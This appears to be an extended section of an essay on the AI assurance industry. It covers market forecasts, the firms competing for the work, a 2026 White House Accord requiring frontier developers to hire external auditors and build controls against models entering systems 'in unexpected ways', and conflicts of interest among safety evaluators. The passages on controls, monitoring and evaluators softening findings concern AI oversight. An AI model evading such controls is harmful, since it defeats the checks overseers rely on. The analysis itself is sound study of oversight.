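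Existing clients and familiar names give the large accounting firms an advantage. PwC sells a service called Assurance for AI, which it says can give boards, regulators and customers confidence that a system is effective and fair. KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its own AI agents and is joining the consortium of security executives that helps shape the standard. A co-founder of AIUC, the company that issues the certificate, said this was "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship". KPMG could end up holding the certificate, influencing its criteria and selling related services.

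Accountants' professional bodies are also claiming the work, as we would expect from Abbott's account of competing occupations. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* says that a joint report by several of these bodies calls the profession ideally positioned to meet the demand. The bodies also want accountants to help develop the criteria for AI assurance, according to NYSSCPA, New York State's society of certified public accountants.

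Security assessors such as Schellman, A-LIGN and Sensiba checked how companies protect data before they moved into AI. Schellman, the first firm accredited to audit for AIUC-1, also sells SOC reports, ISO certificates and assessments of payment-card security. The AI part of this business is very new. According to Sensiba, the American accreditation body ANAB approved its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, in September 2024, and approved Sensiba the following May.

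Software companies sell tools to the assessors, and some of those tools are AI agents that need assessing too. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) describes one such company, Fieldguide. Its agents hold an AIUC-1 certificate, and its platform supports AIUC-1 audits of other companies' agents. AIUC's co-founder said that auditors can now "confidently certify AI agents are safe to deploy", but a test of resistance to attack cannot establish that an agent is safe to deploy.

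The specialised firms' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, where outside checks were routine before AI. DSIT found that most buyers want assurance to protect their reputation and may not appreciate its other benefits. Members of the public looked for familiar brands, word of mouth and quality marks when deciding whether to trust a technology. A buyer who mainly fears bad publicity therefore has a good reason to hire a famous firm, even if another firm is better at finding faults.

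### Two forecasts for 2035

The consultancy Frontier Economics produced the £1.01 billion estimate for DSIT. Its report, *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market*, forecasts that the market will reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it keeps growing about as fast as it did over the previous five years. In September 2025, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* gave a figure almost three times as high, £18.8 billion.

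The yearly growth rate g that each forecast implies comes from

1.01 × (1 + g)^11 = value in 2035, in billions of pounds.

| Forecast for 2035 | Published | Assumption | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion | November 2024 | Past growth continues, and many of the market's present barriers remain | About 18% |
| £18.8 billion | September 2025 | Barriers to widespread AI adoption come down | About 30% |

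The lower forecast extends a trend and needs no new policy. The higher one depends on how much AI organisations use. DSIT calls assurance a derivative product because the more AI organisations use, the more they need checked. The roadmap doesn't show how the £18.8 billion was calculated, so readers can't tell how much extra AI use it assumes or which barriers would have to be removed.

The lower forecast in DSIT's study describes what would happen without new policy, but people soon used it to argue for new policy. The body of the study says the market could reach £6.53 billion even if many barriers persist. The minister's foreword says the market could move beyond that figure "if action is taken", which is defensible, since growth beyond the trend might well need action. But on the day of publication techUK (2024), a trade association for technology companies, reported that the market could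 pass £6.5 billion "if market barriers are addressed", and BCS, the professional body for IT, also describes the projection as assuming action.

Neither forecast has much evidence behind it. DSIT's study found 84 specialised firms, up from 17 in a government study the year before, but the two used different search methods, so the increase is not a reliable measure of growth. The boundaries of the market are also vague. The roadmap gives the number of firms as 524 in one place and refers to "161 UK-based assurance firms" in another, without explaining how the figures relate. DSIT also commissioned a separate study of companies that secure AI and other software, Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security*. A firm paid to attack models could reasonably be counted in either the assurance market or the security market.

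Growth in the wider AI sector suggests that 18% a year could be too low. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* estimates that the British AI sector's gross value added doubled from £5.8 billion in 2023 to £11.8 billion in 2024. The number of firms in the study also rose by 58%, so some of that growth may come from including firms that were previously missed. If spending on assurance even roughly follows the use of AI, an 18% trend measured mostly before 2024 is out of date. On the other hand, DSIT values Britain's much older cyber security assurance industry at nearly £4 billion, and even the lower forecast puts AI assurance well above that by 2035, which may be too high.

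Much less evidence is available for other countries. DSIT says Britain's market is larger, relative to its economy, than those of the United States, Germany and France.

A new count of the market could eventually show which forecast is closer, but it is too early for that. For 2026, the lower forecast implies a market of about £1.4 billion and the higher one about £1.7 billion, and a change in definitions could easily produce a gap of that size. In June 2026, techUK was still quoting the 2024 estimate.

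Sellers' predictions are harder to check because they seldom contain a number or a date. PwC's head of assurance in the United States says "the need for trust has never been greater". EY writes that stakeholders "will demand continuous oversight" of AI systems. In May 2026 Schellman's chief executive, Avani Desai, called independent validation "the baseline" in a statement about Fieldguide's certificate. These statements may turn out to be true, but they are advertisements, too vague for later events to disprove. DSIT's 2024 survey of 1,347 British business leaders suggests that demand is weaker than the sellers imply. Nearly all were familiar with risk assessments, but only 35% with red-teaming.

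### How the White House Accord creates customers

A government can bring customers to assurance firms much faster than advertising can. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Later statements list xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, under SpaceX.

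*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document under which a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator should check again. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The Accord creates no legal duties, though it acknowledges that governments may eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called it morally binding. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the approach self-regulatory.

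The Accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should among other things stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways".

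The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet its December deadline by signing a contract. Oddly, the companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for the auditors to check, and each company writes its own standards. This order may be sensible if the auditors help to make the standards stricter, but an auditor could also spend its first weeks advising a client on criteria that it will later apply to that client.

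Firms that sell assurance responded quickly. On 4 November the accounting firm EY published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026), a guide that discusses how company boards can strengthen their oversight of AI. Megan Duggan is a partner in EY's risk consulting practice, and EY also sells assurance. Only six companies signed the Accord, so a guide for boards in general is useful to EY mainly if other companies start to treat the Accord as a model.

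Two days later Desai (2026), Schellman's chief executive, wrote in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article for Fortune, that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties, open methods and an outside check on the quality of their work. The article acknowledges that Schellman sells the kind of service it discusses.

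On 9 November, Federal News Network published *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary in which Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN calls for rules for auditors under the Accord. According to its summary, a credible market protects the public and also protects auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't".

Desai and Sullivan have identified a real gap, which readers can confirm for themselves because the document is only two pages long. Their remedies need more scrutiny. Minimum qualifications could keep out incompetent assessors, but they could also keep out a small research group that is excellent at testing models and has never sought accreditation. Desai recognises a similar danger for customers, warning that smaller developers could be unable to afford an expensive process.

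Six contracts are too few to create an industry, though some may be very large, as Anthropic's evaluation deal with Accenture is. For most assurance firms, companies that must buy assurance because of a law or contract are more important customers. British users of AI assurance increasingly look to the EU's AI Act and New York's law on hiring tools when deciding what to buy, according to research that DSIT cites. Demand that depends on a law can disappear for a while, as may have happened when the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems.

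Private buyers are beginning to create demand too. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that investors ask for assurance evidence before investing in a company, insurers consider it when deciding on cover, and purchasing teams are starting to write AI governance into contracts. techUK's members include assurance firms, so this account comes partly from companies that sell assurance.

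### What governments want from the industry

Britain's government wants both safer AI and a large assurance industry. In the foreword to DSIT's study, the minister calls assurance "an economic activity in its own right", and the study says Britain is well placed to "capture this market". DSIT planned a glossary of AI terms to help British and American firms understand each other's rules, and hoped it would also "help unlock the commercial potential of the US market". An Imperial College London report on AI security lists economic growth and legal compliance among the benefits the government sees in third-party assurance.

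Public support has a respectable economic justification. Frontier Economics found that the market was below its potential and gave four reasons: information asymmetries, positive externalities, uncertainty about the AI market and coordination failure. Information asymmetries make it hard for buyers to tell good assurance from bad. A positive externality is a benefit to someone who doesn't pay for it. If the hospital group has Vendor A's assistant tested, its patients benefit, and so do other hospitals that use the same product. Because the group pays the full cost, it will probably buy less testing than everyone affected would want. Coordination failure keeps hospitals from agreeing on one definition of an urgent case.

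Frontier Economics suggests that the government raise awareness of AI's risks, give incentives for buying assurance, set up accreditation schemes, support research and encourage consortiums. All five measures could make systems safer, and they would also make the market bigger, which is what DSIT had asked about.

Gross value added, however, is a poor measure of safety. If a university published a free test that showed how many strokes any triage assistant misses, patients would be safer, but the consultancies that now charge for such comparisons would earn less. A certificate that nobody reads still adds to gross value added if a vendor pays for it. A department that has publicised a forecast of £18.8 billion would find it easier to present the certificate as a success than the free test.

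DSIT has not acted solely to promote growth. It has been developing AI Management Essentials, a free self-assessment tool that offers some of what companies would otherwise get from paid advisers, and it hopes to build the tool into government purchasing. The wish to export may also encourage quality, since foreign customers will have little use for a British certificate if certified systems keep failing. But other governments want this business too. In February 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation launched a global pilot that pairs assurance firms with organisations using generative AI. Competing for this business gives a country reason to set strict standards, so that its certificates are credible, but also to relax them to attract companies.

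### A shortage of people who can do the work

Both forecasts depend on firms finding enough staff. In 2024 each person in British AI assurance added about £80,000 of value. If that figure stayed the same, a market of £6.53 billion would need about 81,000 people, and one of £18.8 billion about 234,000. The entire British AI sector employed 86,139 people in 2024. Better tools will probably let each assessor do more, and AI agents already do some of the work. Even so, reaching the higher forecast would require either enormous recruitment or a great deal of trust in AI to check other AI systems.

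Assurance firms already struggle to recruit, according to the UK government. An assessor may need to understand machine learning, law, the standards for managing AI and the client's industry, and few people know all of these. The government and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, studied the skills AI auditors need and found that every audit role requires knowledge of risks, regulation and the sector concerned. People who audit governance also need skills such as leadership, while those who test systems need much deeper technical knowledge. Firms mostly train their own staff because the available courses are expensive or of little practical use.

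Given this research, accountants seem to have a stronger claim to some assurance tasks than to others. Lee White, an accounting leader who contributed to a 2025 policy paper that EY hosts, writes that accountants are "already equipped to evaluate systems". They are probably well equipped to check whether Vendor A followed its own procedure before it changed models, but checking whether the new model misunderstands a patient who reports only dizziness is a different job. Desai, who runs an accounting firm, acknowledges that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system.

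Skilled assessors also need to see the system, and clients often don't show them enough. Some fear exposing trade secrets such as training data, or creating a security risk by handing over more than the assessor needs. Others have never kept proper records of how their system works. An assurance firm that depends on the client's fee is in a weak position to insist on more access.

Qualifications don't yet help buyers much. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but the government says their quality is hard to judge, and none comes from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. BusinessWorld's *What boards should demand from AI* points to some progress in ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025 that sets competence requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. The standard would help the hospital group judge whoever issued a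 vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but not choose someone to test a triage assistant.

DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum report which found that more than 38% of the AI governance tools it reviewed mentioned, recommended or used faulty measures that could cause harm. An inexperienced assessor who relies on such a tool may charge a client for an assessment that gives them false confidence.

In June 2026 Britain launched an AI Assurance Consortium to turn this trade into a profession, an approach the government had preferred to other forms of quality control. BCS chairs it and DSIT supports it. In its first year the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, describe the skills different roles require, and map the information assessors need from their clients. A certification scheme for individuals could follow, probably starting with auditors. The government is also putting £11 million,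 about 1% of the market's estimated value in 2024, into a fund for new assurance methods.

The consortium's members have their own interests. BCS called for a register of AI assurance professionals before it became chair, and it already runs certification schemes, so it could be a natural candidate to run this one. techUK leads the consortium's industry group, which represents companies that build, buy and deploy AI. Some of the companies being assessed will therefore have a say in what information assessors can expect. They know best what they can safely share, but there is also information they would prefer to withhold.

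None of this will be ready for the first auditors hired under the White House Accord. The six American companies need auditors by the end of December 2026, but the consortium's first year ends around June 2027, and certification would come later. People who can test a frontier model are scarce, so if those companies hire the best of them, the hospital group's consultancy may have to send someone less experienced.

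## When advice serves the adviser

The safety consultancy that told the hospital group to buy Vendor A's triage assistant with monitoring also sells monitoring subscriptions. This is a fact about the consultancy's situation, but some people would treat it as an accusation and reject the advice. Others would also treat it as an accusation, and would think it unfair to mention unless somebody could show that the advice was bad.

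### Conflict, bias, bad faith and error

The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a guide for American medicine, defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. For the consultancy, the primary interest is the hospital group's need for a safe assistant, and the secondary one is the income from subscriptions. Secondary interests are usually legitimate, since consultants have to earn a living, but they become objectionable when they outweigh the job the client is paying for.

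The consultancy has a conflict of interest from the day it takes the contract, even if its advice is perfect. It is biased if the subscription shifts its judgement, which can happen without the consultants noticing. It acts in bad faith if the consultants believe Vendor B is safer and say the opposite. It is wrong if Vendor B is in fact safer, whatever the reason for the mistake, since even a consultant with nothing to sell can misread a test. A dishonest consultant can also recommend the better product by luck.

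The National Academies reject two replies that people accused of a conflict often give: that they would never let money sway them, and that critics should judge the advice and leave the adviser's finances alone. Outsiders can seldom discover why someone made a decision, and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Most people who rely on a professional judgement can't assess it, and those who can may not be able to until the damage is done. Many decisions are also close, with plausible reasons on each side. The hospital group's choice between two respectable vendors is one of these, so a small bias could settle it without leaving a trace.

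A conflict of obligation can look like a conflict of interest. If an evaluator promises a developer secrecy and then finds a fault that endangers patients, the National Academies would call this a conflict of obligation, because both duties have a fair claim to come first. That doesn't excuse an evaluator who keeps quiet to protect next year's contract, because keeping the contract is a financial interest, not a duty.

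### What an adviser may stand to gain

The most obvious interest is the fee. An adviser paid by the buyer has some reason to make the job look large, and one paid by the vendor has a reason to please the vendor. Advisers can earn much more from repairs than from the assessment that leads to them. Future contracts can be worth more than either, and they affect an adviser's behaviour even when the present contract pays the same whatever the findings.

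Individual assessors have interests that don't appear in their employer's accounts. An assessor who hopes to work for a frontier developer in two years has a reason to avoid making enemies there, and one who used to work for a developer may still own its shares. A nonprofit that refuses developers' money can have a similar problem if it depends on a donor whose fortune consists partly of such shares. A report that damaged the developer would also leave the donor with less to give.

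Concern for their reputation can lead researchers to raise an alarm, since an alarming discovery brings attention and invitations, or to stay quiet, since a false alarm can embarrass them. People also like to believe that the work they enjoy is the work the world needs. A researcher who loves experimenting with models will easily conclude that safety requires more experiments, and may be slow to see the case for stopping AI development.

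Loyalty to a cause is harder to classify. A strong belief that AI could kill everyone isn't a conflict of interest, any more than a lung specialist's hatred of smoking is. A conflict arises when an adviser's friendships, standing or funding depend on continuing to hold the belief, because they would then lose something by changing their mind, even if no client had ever paid them to hold it.

Rules about conflicts of interest mostly concern money. The National Academies say this is because money is easier to measure and regulate, and do not claim that it corrupts people more than other interests do. A hospital that asks its consultancy only about income will therefore get clear answers about money but will not learn about other interests that could bias the advice.

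### Faults that only the seller can see

*The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, contrasts goods whose quality the buyer may never learn with clothes, which a shopper can judge before buying, and wine, which a shopper can judge after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973) named the first kind "credence goods" in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, and car repair became the standard example. A driver whose car runs again knows that the problem has gone, but not whether the car needed a new engine or a turn of a screwdriver.

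Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways an expert can exploit this ignorance. Overtreatment is selling an expensive remedy when a cheap one would do. Undertreatment is selling a remedy too weak for the problem. Overcharging is billing for work the expert didn't do. A safety consultancy could overtreat by selling monitoring for an assistant that rarely changes, undertreat by offering staff a training course when the model itself is faulty, or overcharge by billing for alarm reviews it never carried out.

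Some invented figures show how strong the temptation could be. Say the consultancy makes a profit of £20,000 on an assessment and £200,000 on repairs, and half of the clients who hear of a problem buy the repairs. A clean report is worth £20,000. A report of a problem is worth

£20,000 + ½ × £200,000 = £120,000.

Each time the consultancy reports a problem, it gains £100,000 on average, whether or not the problem is real. The risk of exposure could offset this gain, but if clients discover one false alarm in ten, each discovery would have to cost the firm at least £1 million in lost business.

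On the same figures, the consultancy earns most by reporting that the assistant is acceptable once somebody fixes it. If it reports that the assistant is beyond repair, the hospital buys nothing further and the consultancy earns only its £20,000. "Buy Vendor A, with monitoring" is the more profitable kind of verdict. It may be correct, but the hospital should notice that the consultancy would earn less from a simple yes or no.

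Research on other trades suggests that the worry is realistic. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a doctor's relative to have one of seven major operations. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a more direct Swiss test, in which a patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 dentists and 50 of them recommended some. That number is disturbing for a licensed profession, although most of the dentists recommended no treatment.

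Computer repairers in Austria behaved worse when customers mentioned that an insurer would pay. Their average bill rose by more than 80%, from about €70. A hospital's purchasing manager is in much the same position as the insured customer, because the hospital pays but the manager might be blamed for an accident.

In theory, a market can keep experts honest. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that it will if customers are alike, if a customer who accepts a diagnosis also has to accept the repair, and if either customers can verify which repair they received or the expert is liable when it fails. Experts then do best by setting prices that remove their own incentive to cheat. If customers can verify the repair, for example, experts will earn the same profit on every repair. A consultancy that followed this rule would charge more for its assessments and sell monitoring at cost.

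AI assurance meets these conditions poorly. Hospitals differ, and any of them can take a consultancy's report to another firm for the repairs. Liability is hard to apply because even a well-repaired assistant will miss some strokes, so a missed stroke doesn't prove that the repair was bad. When failures are rare and severe, the buyer knows even less than a driver does, because a car that starts is good evidence that it works, while a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that anyone prevented one.

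Some drivers ask the mechanic to put the replaced part in the boot. Similarly, the hospital could ask for the exact patient messages that made the assistant fail, with its answers before and after the repair. A nurse could read them in an afternoon.

A more thorough remedy, which Darby and Karni discussed in 1973, is to buy the diagnosis from one firm and the repair from another. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report a laboratory experiment in which participants played doctors and patients. Separating diagnosis from treatment reduced overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%, and the overall gain was small and not statistically significant. Separation also wastes effort when the firm that found a fault already knows most of what it needs to repair it, as is often true of software.

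### Bootleggers and Baptists

An adviser can also profit from a rule that makes everyone buy advice. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained why such rules attract odd allies. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor shops on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because Sunday closing shut down their legal competitors for a day. Regulators were content too, because the laws were easy to administer.

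In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that lasting social regulation needs both groups. Baptists make the public, moral case, and bootleggers put some of their expected profits into politics. Yandle looks for the bootleggers in a law's details. Bootleggers would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it, which would take away their customers. In 1977 an American clean air law made every new coal-fired power station install expensive scrubbers to clean its smoke, even if it burned clean coal. Interests tied to dirtier eastern coal celebrated along with most environmental groups.

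AI assurance has people in both roles, although those in the bootleggers' role are doing nothing illegal. Many safety researchers want compulsory checks because they fear a disaster, and assurance firms would earn money from the same checks. Yandle's attention to detail can help separate the two motives. One law might require an accredited assessor to examine every AI product that a hospital buys. Another might require the hospital to know how many strokes the product misses among its own patients, but let it choose how to find out. Patients could benefit from either law, but only the first guarantees work for accredited assessors. A specialist who insists on the first and shows no interest in the second is probably motivated at least partly by the prospect of that work.

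The theory doesn't show whether a rule is good. Yandle's own examples include the logging restrictions that protected the northern spotted owl in the 1990s. The restrictions raised timber prices, and the timber company Weyerhaeuser, which could still log its own land, earned $86.6 million in one quarter, 81% more than a year earlier. That profit did not weaken the protection of the owl's habitat. Almost every rule enriches somebody, so a critic who looks for bootleggers will nearly always find some.

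Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model of expert services by Fong and colleagues in which some experts always tell the truth. These honest experts make customers more willing to accept any expert's recommendation, so a dishonest expert can charge more for treatment the customer doesn't need. Under some conditions, adding honest experts to the market therefore gives dishonest ones more reason to cheat. If the same thing happens in AI safety, researchers who have earned the public's trust are unintentionally making it easier for others to sell worthless certificates.

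### Seventeen interviews about capture

Critics who suspect bootleggers often speak of regulatory capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define it as a policy that harms the public interest and results from an industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes good laws that a company lobbied for and bad laws that industry did not influence.

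In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy, mostly in the United States, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most. The table gives the six that came up most often. Its last column is hypothetical and shows how an assurance firm could use the same methods.

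| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 | What AI companies do | What an assurance firm could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer officials towards certain problems, measures and default standards | Present its own test as the natural measure of safety |
| Advocacy | 13 | Meet officials privately, at dinners and on panels | Urge officials to make outside checks compulsory |
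| Academic capture | 10 | Fund laboratories and provide computing power | Fund research on the methods it sells |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold facts and publicise favourable cases | Publicise the faults it found and omit its false alarms |
| Status | 7 | Trade on a reputation for technical knowledge | Suggest that only specialists can understand the risk |
| Media capture | 7 | Sponsor articles and co-host events | Supply the press with experts and opinion articles |

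In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 model of capture, established companies seek strict rules to keep out newcomers. Most of the interviewees feared the opposite, that AI companies would obtain weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. One of them thought developers weren't yet trying to do this because they had not turned their models into successful businesses. That reason no longer applies, as Anthropic's record share sale shows.

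Wei and colleagues studied companies that build, use or supply AI, so their counts don't measure how much influence safety groups have. The sample was small and not random, and the counts show how many interviews a channel of influence came up in, rather than how well it works. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy. The interviews are good evidence that informed people worry about industry setting the agenda, but much weaker evidence that any particular AI law has been captured.

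### How far an interest weakens a warning

A consultancy's financial interest in a claim cannot make the claim false, but it matters when the hospital has to take the consultancy's word. The value of someone's word depends on whether they would have said the same thing if the facts were different. If the consultancy gives the hospital ten patient messages that Vendor A's assistant misread, the hospital can type them in and check for itself, and the consultancy's income no longer matters much.

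Suppose the hospital group starts with a 20% suspicion that a vendor is unsafe. An adviser then calls the vendor unsafe. Let a be the share of unsafe vendors that this adviser calls unsafe, and b the share of safe vendors that the adviser also calls unsafe. The probability that the vendor really is unsafe is now

0.2 × a / (0.2 × a + 0.8 × b).

If an impartial adviser condemns 90% of unsafe vendors and 10% of safe ones, a condemnation raises the probability that a vendor is unsafe from 20% to 69%. An adviser who gains from alarm might condemn 95% of unsafe vendors but also 60% of safe ones, in which case a condemnation raises the probability only to 28%. The table also includes an adviser who gains from reassurance and condemns 40% of unsafe vendors and 5% of safe ones.

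| Adviser | Chance that the vendor is unsafe, after "unsafe" | Chance that the vendor is unsafe, after "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 69% | 3% |
| Gains from alarm | 28% | 3% |
| Gains from reassurance | 67% | 14% |

The alarmist's warning is weak evidence, but it still slightly raises the probability that the vendor is unsafe. It would be worthless only if the adviser condemned safe and unsafe vendors equally often. So it is also a mistake to conclude that a vendor is safe just because the adviser profits from alarm.

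Advice that goes against the adviser's interest keeps most of its value. When the alarmist, who has every reason to find a fault, reports none, the report is as reassuring to the hospital as an impartial adviser's would be. A warning from someone who is paid to reassure is almost as strong as an impartial one.

Several weak warnings can add up. Five alarmists who worked separately would together raise the probability to about 71%, slightly more than one impartial adviser would. But if all five sell monitoring and read the same alarming article, the fifth opinion adds very little to the first.

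In practice, the hospital doesn't know the figures for its own consultancy. If it thinks the consultancy is equally likely to be the impartial adviser or the alarmist, a warning should raise its suspicion to about 40%. It could refine that estimate by asking how many of the consultancy's last 20 assessments found nothing wrong. A firm that has never issued a clean report is a poor guide, unless all its clients really did have problems.

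### An article in Fortune

Avani Desai's Fortune article about the missing rules for assessors in the White House Accord is a good test of this reasoning, because Desai's firm, Schellman, sells assessments, as the article discloses. The head of an assurance firm would have good commercial reasons to write such an article whether or not the missing rules mattered, so Desai's decision to write it is almost no evidence that they do.

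Most of the argument, however, does not depend on anyone's word. Desai imagines a developer that hires a firm to evaluate safety controls that the firm helped to design. The firm agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Readers can see for themselves that this could happen, whether the example comes from Desai, a Schellman competitor or a philosopher.

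Some of the recommendations would help Schellman, while others could hurt it. Minimum qualifications and accreditation would favour firms that already have them. A rule against firms reviewing controls that they helped to design would hurt rivals with large consulting businesses more than it would hurt a firm that specialises in assessments. But disclosing commercial ties and submitting to outside quality reviews would be a burden on Schellman, and keeping requirements affordable for smaller developers could mean cheaper assessments.

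One of Desai's endorsements calls for more caution. The article describes a new joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC as "promising". The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification and retests AI agents every quarter. Schellman does both SOC 2 examinations and AIUC-1 certification. The combination may well be an improvement, since a quarterly test would catch some of the changes that an annual one misses. But the disclosure mentions AI assurance only in general terms, and a reader who didn't know what Schellman sells could miss how closely the offering matches the firm's own services.

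Yandle's question about details suggests a way to improve Desai's proposal. Instead of relying on qualifications and accreditation, which describe the assessor, a government could plant faults in several AI systems, give the systems to each applicant, and accept anyone who found enough of the faults. Schellman might pass easily, and so might a small laboratory that has never sought accreditation. A buyer would learn more from that result than from either one's credentials.

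### Selling both the problem and the cure

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made a broader accusation in a 2023 essay on the website of his investment firm, a16z. He used Yandle's terms to suggest that some apparent Baptists are also bootleggers, because universities, think tanks, activist groups and media outlets pay them to attack AI. As SiliconANGLE (2023) reported, Andreessen thinks the naive idealists in such movements lose, while the cynics get regulatory capture and protection from competition.

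The accusation has since become easier to make. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that AI safety groups were recruiting online content creators to spread warnings about AI. It also wrote that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. If a movement advertises a danger that most experts doubt, and some of its members then charge companies to check whether they are safe from it, outsiders will reasonably wonder whether the concern or the business came first.

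But Andreessen applies Yandle's theory too loosely. Bootleggers profit from the restriction itself, whereas a think tank pays its researcher the same salary whether or not Congress passes a law. The researcher does benefit from keeping the subject alarming enough to attract donors, but that benefit lasts only while the argument continues, and winning it completely could put the researcher out of work. An assurance firm fits the theory much better because a legal requirement for assurance would bring it customers for years.

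Safety specialists often answer the charge of self-interest by saying that they could earn more elsewhere. Many have the skills that frontier developers pay for, and someone who leaves a developer for a nonprofit usually gives up salary and perhaps shares. This is good evidence that they are sincere but weaker evidence that they are right, since people who have made sacrifices for a belief can find it painful to abandon. Someone who has left a nonprofit to found a company that sells certificates cannot give the same answer.

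Another reply is that the critics have interests too. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and in 2023 it said it would support political candidates who opposed what it called misguided regulation. Wei and colleagues cite Andreessen among industry figures whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests. They also cite an estimate that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI issues in Washington in 2023. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that in 2026 political groups with Silicon Valley money were campaigning for fewer restrictions.

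All this is a fair reason to discount the critics' word too, but it doesn't make anyone else's more credible. If the hospital group hears from an alarmist and an optimist who both have something to sell, it has two weak pieces of evidence and should look for a way to test their claims.

The best reply is that evaluators have reputations to protect. An evaluator who keeps reporting faults that nobody can reproduce will lose clients and colleagues' respect, and one who misses an obvious fault will look foolish when a user finds it. Reputation is a good check on claims that others can test quickly, such as whether a certain prompt makes a model reveal patient records, but a very weak check on predictions of catastrophe. A warning that hasn't come true may only be early, and if people heed it and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the warning was wrong or the precautions worked.

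For reputation to keep sellers honest, they also need future business worth protecting. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment in which sellers of expert services cheated more when they competed on price, partly because low prices made a good reputation less valuable. Buyers who choose the cheapest certificate should therefore not expect its issuer to care much about being right.

The charge is therefore strongest against a firm that says, without evidence, that every buyer needs its services, and weak against a published test result. Forecasts of disaster fall in between, because listeners must rely heavily on the forecasters' judgement and the forecasters have conflicting interests.

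### When reassurance pays better

Andreessen accuses safety specialists of exaggerating danger. Evaluators who work for developers have a reason to understate it. Suppose a developer has an 80% chance of renewing an evaluator's £1 million contract after a mild report, and a 50% chance after a damning one. The damning report then costs the evaluator £300,000 in expected revenue. The evaluator can work this out for itself, so the developer doesn't need to make any threats.

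Economists would call the result undertreatment. It can take subtle forms, such as a test that omits the most worrying use, a serious finding placed in an appendix, or a deadline that falls before the hardest experiment. Desai describes a developer that disputes a finding about a security flaw or presses the evaluator to narrow its scope. An evaluator who gives way will mislead readers, even if every sentence in the report is true.

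Access can influence evaluators as money does. An evaluator who takes no fee may still need the developer's permission to test its next model, and can do little useful work without it. In 2026 critics made this complaint about several well-known evaluators. Friendship matters too. One expert told Wei and colleagues that auditors attend and speak at some of the same policy events as the companies they might assess, and suspected that this gave the industry some indirect influence over them. These events are hard to avoid in a small field, and evaluators learn useful things at them, but it is more awkward to write a harsh report about people they expect to meet again soon.

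An evaluator can feel both pressures at once. If a developer pays a firm both to test a model and to repair it, the firm has reason to find many small, fixable faults and no fatal ones. Its reports would look critical, with long lists of problems and the dates by which the developer had solved them. But a long list would not show that the firm was independent, because it would lose most by finding that the developer should not release the model at all.

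Vendor A's brochure may quote a favourable evaluation that the underlying model's developer paid for. If that evaluator leans towards reassurance as much as the one in the last row of the table, the hospital group's suspicion should fall only from 20% to 14%. The group could learn more by asking whether the evaluator has ever published a report that made a paying client delay a release.

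## The 2026 dispute over independent evaluators

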